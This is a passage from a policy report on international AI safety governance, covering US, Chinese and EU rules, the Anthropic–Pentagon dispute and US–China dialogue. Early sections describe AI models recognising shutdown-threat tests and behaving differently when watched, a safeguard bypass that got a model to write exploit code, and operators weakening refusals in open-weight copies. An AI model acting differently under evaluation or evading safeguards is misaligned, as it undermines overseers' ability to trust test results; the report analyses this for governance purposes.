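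Concordia AI is concerned about loss of control, but it promotes AI safety and so has a reason to draw attention to such dangers. CAICT gave the risk medium-to-low priority in its 2025 report because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover the risk. The testers therefore agree much more about misuse, where they have comparable evidence, than about whether a future system would stay under human control.

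### When models recognise a test

Researchers often test for loss of control by putting a model in a fictional situation and watching what it does. The results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that the situation is a test. Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test in which someone plans to shut a model down or threatens its goals. It measured how often each model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. The rate was nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

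Suppose that all four misbehave in 5% of test runs, and never in a run where they recognise the test. The 5% must then come entirely from the other runs, so the rate of misbehaviour when a model does not recognise the test is

5% ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised).

| Model | Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour when it does not recognise the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 80% | 5% | 25% |
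| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 5% | 12.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% | 5% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 5% | 6.0% |

The misbehaviour figures are invented, but they show how four models with the same test score could differ by a factor of four in ordinary use. The correction could also go the other way, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction might play along and behave worse than it would in reality. Without knowing which effect is larger, one cannot safely rank an American model against a Chinese one on such a test.

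Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty. More capable models have generally recognised tests more often, so the difference probably reflects ability more than nationality. On a different set of tasks, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports a higher rate for the Chinese model, Kimi K3, which referred to the test set-up in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. LatchBio used a looser standard than Neo Research, counting any mention of a grader or a reference answer, and such a mention does not necessarily mean that the model was hiding anything.

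Both measures may miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. A forum thread by Ivanov quotes a developer's report that found very high rates of this unstated recognition in one Claude model. When researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often than two other Claude models did without this interference. The experiment required access to the model's internal workings. Outsiders can get that access to an open-weight Chinese model by downloading it, but they need the developer's permission for a closed American model. In this respect, a suspicious foreign government can examine open-weight Chinese models more easily.

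### Safeguards in open-weight models

When someone in another country downloads an open-weight model, the filters and monitoring on the developer's own service do not come with it. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the new operator can weaken them.

CAISI tried to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards only with prompts and did not remove them, so it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. An operator can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary purpose, such as customer service. Even if Z.ai keeps every promise about the model it released, it may have no influence over an altered copy running in Brazil or Germany.

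This matters more as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. If an American developer withholds a dangerous ability, a similar one may therefore be available to download only a few months later. Developers could still use those months to fix vulnerable software.

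A model's political leanings also remain when its weights are run in another country. When the Oversight Board used DeepSeek models through a cloud service hosted mainly in the United States, the models still refused about a third of requests to criticise governments that punish dissent. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found such bias in every model it covered, and warns that this bias could extend information controls intended for people in China to Chinese communities abroad. A foreign operator can try to train these leanings out, just as it can remove safeguards, but most users won't know whether it has.

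Chinese scholars also worry about foreign models entering China. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open-source models, track their spread or look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. According to Concordia AI, they propose a permanent assessment centre that would sort models into three risk levels based on their abilities and how widely available they are. The centre could test the copies Chinese companies actually use, regardless of what the original developer had promised, but it would struggle to find copies that people run privately.

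## How governments change what developers promise and do

Governments can turn a voluntary test into a legal duty, pay companies to drop a restriction, or order a model off the market at short notice. A rival that wants to rely on a foreign developer's promise therefore has to predict what that developer's government will do.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users to do things that it prohibited for ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

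In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

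The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

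On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The declaration would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March.

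Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

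The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law with hostile states in mind and that it did not fit a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

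Lin's findings only partly resolve Katsas's concern. Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, but it trains each replacement and could teach it to refuse certain tasks. However, the Pentagon tests every new model before using it, and the designation was a severe response to a risk that testing might catch. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

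The Pentagon stopped using Claude without waiting for the courts. It had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by September and had stopped using all Anthropic products by early October, the BBC reported. The move finished about two months late because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its intentions than any published principle, because keeping its word was very expensive. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the refusal should not reassure foreigners much. One of the two restrictions protected only Americans, and Anthropic would let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.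 The refusal also did not stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI elsewhere.

### From banning military work to seeking it

OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the military ban in its Llama licence. Google dropped its weapons pledge three months later. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, the same ceiling as Anthropic's.

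The companies generally said these changes supported national security or democracies, and their executives may well believe it. But companies that kept restrictions also risked losing government work. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which left companies little room to negotiate limits. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Officials later described early use of frontier models tuned for the military, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

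OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and said it included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. He was describing a direct competitor on the day he lost the contract, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. This suggests that some of the people who build these models share values across companies, even when their employers sign different contracts.

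A presidential memo in June 2026 went further. As Constantin describes it, suppliers may not disable, degrade or modify a model that American forces depend on without the government's prior approval. This rule addresses Michael's fear of sabotage, but it could also delay a safety measure. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer should not deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring below its own threshold. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered such a risk in a model already in military use, it might need the Pentagon's permission to withdraw it.

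### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models because it feared that the company's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Developers in India lost access overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in America's use of export controls.

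The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but CyberScoop also reported that these abilities were not cutting-edge.

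Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It succeeds in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The government had clearly made a developer strengthen a safeguard, but users could still do what the safeguard blocks with a Chinese model.

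Anthropic also made new promises to the American government. It will let officials test important models and their safeguards before release, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government research. It hopes these arrangements could be the start of a template for global coordination. For now, they make the company more predictable to American officials than to Indian or French officials, who received no similar promises and learned that an American order could cut off a model without warning.

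### Voluntary testing and unfinished laws

Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing ten days before the suspension. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead (PBS, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

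The National Security Agency will run the order's classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for tests that could teach people how to attack computers, but it prevents foreign developers from learning what an American rival's model had to pass. The White House insisted that it was not conducting "AI model oversight", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Developers still have good reason to cooperate, because the Fable 5 suspension showed that the government can block a release it dislikes.

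Congress has not replaced this arrangement with a law. In June, a bipartisan draft proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals that would instead let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

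State governments have done more to make safety promises binding. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes part of what companies volunteered to do in Seoul mandatory. But each company still writes its own framework, and the fine is small compared with the revenue from a successful model.

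### How a Chinese model gets permission

China has required many public AI services to register since August 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Registration works as follows:

1. The developer checks its training data, tests the model's answers and writes a security assessment.
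2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves.
4. The national regulator reviews the application and, if it approves, adds the service to a public list.

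A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure. Some larger developers have had to try more than once to register their own models. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, 2024) that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies what to change, and passed after a months-long process.

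The 2024 version of the technical standard sets pass marks for the developer's own tests. Reviewers check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last rule stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics or history.

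These pass marks suit a regulator that wants to keep unacceptable answers rare, but they would be far too lenient for the most dangerous knowledge. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, yet one accurate set of instructions for a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Under the 2024 standard, developers were supposed to pay attention to biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but it set no pass mark for them.

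The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A company could therefore use an internal AI research system more dangerous than any chatbot without ever having to register it. Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference concluded that Chinese laboratories treat safety as regulatory compliance, and these were the rules the laboratories had to follow. Complying gives developers experience in testing, record-keeping and dealing with inspectors, which would be useful if the government added severe risks to the test.

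### China's export controls and allegations of military ties

China also wants more control over who uses its AI abroad. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft would exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

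The draft Chinese rules would not restrict foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, which is the kind of access the American order took away from Fable 5's users. They would mainly affect copies of models that leave the country. The rules could slow the spread of a dangerous open-weight model, and the ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims. They could equally help China keep a commercial advantage, and a foreign government could not tell from a refused licence whether the reason was safety or commerce.

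American officials have accused several Chinese developers of working with China's military. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the armed forces, a decision the company said had no factual basis. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond. That November, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense", and the newspaper could not verify them.

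The public evidence is weak because much of it comes from anonymous officials of a rival government. The denials are also hard to check. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and no Chinese developer is known to have brought lawsuits like Anthropic's. American developers' military ties are much better documented because the Pentagon announces many of its contracts. A Chinese official worried about foreign military AI can find reasons for concern about OpenAI or Google in public sources.

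### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies from any country that offer models in Europe. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

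The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea. Developers of these models must also:

- test them, including with deliberate attacks;
- assess and reduce serious risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model from theft.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and report within two days any incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

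Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 26 companies on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included no major Chinese developer.

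The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

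The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that wanted to refuse military work would have to rely on its contract, as Constantin points out, because it would have no regulator to appeal to.

### Why Mistral still came last

Mistral signed the whole code and works under the strictest law of the three, yet it had the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. This is partly because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

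The law also produces evidence that the index cannot include. A signatory sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office but must publish summaries only where they are needed to reduce risk. Mistral may therefore test more than its score reflects, but only the company and the AI Office can confirm this.

Mistral is still partly responsible, because no European law prevented it from publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul. In July 2025, the month Mistral signed the code, its chief executive Arthur Mensch joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. European governments have also been reluctant to burden the company. During the 2023 negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models, partly to protect young European developers.

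Mistral's score is therefore weak evidence that the AI Act has failed. A better test will be whether its next index score improves, now that the Commission can impose fines, and whether the AI Office publishes enough for outsiders to see why it did or didn't.

### What each government rewards and punishes

The table compares national policy in the United States and China with EU law. American state laws fill some of the gaps in the first column.

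| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Unrestricted military use; giving officials early access to models | Registered services that avoid forbidden content | Documented tests and risk assessments |
| Punishes | Limits on lawful government use; foreign access to models it considers a cyber threat | Unregistered public services and politically unacceptable answers | Missing documents, unmanaged systemic risks and unreported incidents |
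| Mostly ignores | Tests for loss of control; safety limits on military AI | Severe risks in models not offered to the public | Military AI |

Developers that follow their governments' incentives will behave differently from place to place. American developers will concentrate on cybersecurity and on satisfying the Pentagon, Chinese developers will filter political content, and developers that sell in Europe will assess biological risks and loss of control, at least on paper. Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell in Europe, European law may do more than American federal law to make their safety procedures similar. But none of the three governments gives companies that supply its armed forces much reason for restraint.

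Governments also differ in how predictable they are. A company can read the EU's duties years in advance and the Chinese standard before it applies. Fable 5's developer had no such notice. This affects trust because a foreign government can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an order that is imposed and lifted within three weeks.

### Does regulation slow a country's developers?

Trump delayed the testing order because he feared that it would make America lose its lead. Yet Chinese companies have come close to the frontier while needing government approval before they release public chatbots. The Chinese regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as only about six months behind OpenAI.

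China's approval requirement slowed some products at first. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when regulators granted the first approvals. Some of that delay occurred because officials were still writing the rules. They also softened the rules to protect the industry. An early draft required AI output to be true and accurate, while the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

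Registration is hard to blame for the remaining gap between Chinese and American developers, because the United States has far more AI computing power and restricts China's access to advanced chips. Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without regulation. They might have done even better, but they might also have had more trouble with a government that was willing to shut down products it could not control.

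China's experience is also limited to rules that require testing a chatbot's answers before release. This testing takes weeks or months and uses very little computing power compared with training, and a developer can work on its next model in the meantime. China has never tried a rule that stops training when a model becomes too dangerous, which would set developers back far more. Its record supports compulsory testing before release, including the kind that American officials made voluntary, but is not evidence that a country could pause development without falling behind.

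## Do international agreements without inspection change behaviour?

A government can fine a developer at home or take its model off the market, but it has little power over one abroad. Since 2023, governments have tried to make up for this with declarations and pledges about AI. Nearly all of them are voluntary, and none provides for inspection. At most, they can establish norms, shared expectations about proper conduct that have no enforcement of their own.

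### How a norm can work without enforcement

A norm can help just by giving everyone the same reference point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Similarly, two governments that have declared that only a human may decide to launch a nuclear weapon both know the limit without having to negotiate it in a crisis. The limit has to be clear, because if governments promise only to use AI "responsibly", each can decide for itself that it has complied.

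Breaking a norm can also damage a government's reputation, provided somebody finds out. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the restraint game, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. Suppose that being exposed as a cheat subtracts 3. With a one in five chance of exposure, racing alone is worth 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4 on average, so cheating is still better than restraint. With an even chance, it is worth 3.5, and restraint is better.

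Norms also give people an argument to use against their own government. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties work mainly through citizens who cite them in court and in campaigns. The effect was weak in stable autocracies, where such citizens are unlikely to succeed. An AI norm might therefore influence the American or French government more than the Chinese government, although a Chinese official who wants stricter testing could still cite it to colleagues.

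High compliance with an agreement doesn't prove that it changed behaviour. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because they mostly sign ones that require what they would have done anyway. A better test is whether any state gave up something it wanted.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 resembles a possible AI agreement because laboratories and data centres can both serve peaceful and military purposes. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

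The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Around 1974 it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug organisation, as cover for much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

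The lack of inspection also allowed false suspicions to survive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans also had a secret programme until he toured their sites in December 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Even American compliance is therefore weak evidence that the convention restrained anyone.

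Still, the convention seems to have had some effect. It now has nearly 190 members, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union hid its programme at great expense, which it would not have needed to do if nobody cared about the rule. After the programme was exposed, Yeltsin could cite an existing promise when he ordered the work to stop. But Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors, and the American government believes that an offensive programme continues. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system because it thought inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

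A norm like this one can end open competition in a weapon but do little about a secret programme run by a powerful state. AI may be a harder case, because the American military thought it could do without biological weapons, and no major government thinks that about AI.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris

| Agreement | Who signed | What it asks for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
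| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Recognise possible catastrophic harm; cooperate on research | An international scientific report; testing institutes in several countries |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | No shared thresholds at the next summit |
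| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Make AI open, inclusive, sustainable and safe | No specific safety duties |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills, growth and trustworthy AI | Little that outsiders could check |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Test models externally "where appropriate"; share alerts about serious incidents | Too early to tell |

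Bletchley probably had the largest effect. The British and American governments announced their testing institutes around the time of the summit. Both institutes have outlasted a change of government, though each has since dropped "safety" from its name. Britain had already set up the taskforce that became its institute, so the summit may have hastened the decision to create it rather more than caused it.

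The later declarations gained more signatures as they committed countries to less on severe risks. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because governments can refuse for different reasons. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not cover national security enough.

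A norm can also fade when governments stop mentioning it. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary system for developers to report on their safety practices. Officials updated it in May 2026, but Brookings notes that the leaders' texts from the June summit in Évian did not mention it.

France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The testing clause adds little for Anthropic, which had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and the words "where appropriate" let each company decide when the clause applies. Sharing incident alerts could change behaviour, but the signatories set no deadlines. An alert system without the United States and China,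 which build the most advanced models, would also miss many important incidents.

### Human control of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new dialogue. It did not require the United States to change its policy, because the same rule had been in place since 2022, and there is no public evidence that China had planned to automate the decision. The understanding is useful as a reference point, because a later leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to abandon a position that both countries had stated publicly.

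The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. An AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles could lead a president to order a launch even with a human fully in control of the decision. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. It recommends that the United States and China look for red lines they can both accept, and that scholars and retired officers continue the discussion when officials cannot.

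Countries have found it harder to agree on conventional weapons as the texts have become more detailed. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. China declined to endorse a more practical "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on matters such as clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves against their adversaries.

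Brookings reports that a US presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A foreign government could learn more from the revised directive than from America's endorsement in The Hague, because the directive binds American commanders.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so either country could block the result. The decision does not yet restrict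 any weapon, but it gives campaigners a deadline to hold governments to.

### The US–China dialogue from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, who later moved to Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025)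 judged the results modest.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the United States and China never scheduled the second round of talks. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks. China announced the dialogue, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* the following week.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said the aim was a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a way to discuss a shared threat without limiting either state. But the protocol could affect the two countries' companies very differently, because criminals can download the open-weight models that many Chinese developers release,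 whereas they would have to steal a closed American model or trick their way into using it. Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into the practices and "roll those out to the world", which probably did not make them more attractive to Chinese officials.

Expectations for the first talks between the United States and China were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two countries to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers. China called the accusation groundless.

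On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Xinhua described the AI talks held alongside the trade consultations as candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

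The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the next exchange would take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms is harmless in a press release but would matter more in an urgent message, because to most researchers "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people.

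Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's scope on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents and try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This plan is close to Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel. The dialogue would not oblige either government to require anything of developers, and in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead.

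Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that he opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but he also described the pledge as covering only "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

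Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. A ban on autonomy in "any" military decision would rule out many air defence systems that already fire without waiting for a person, while a rule about major operations might change nothing. As described, the pledge goes well beyond the Lima statement, but the detail comes from a television interview with an American official.

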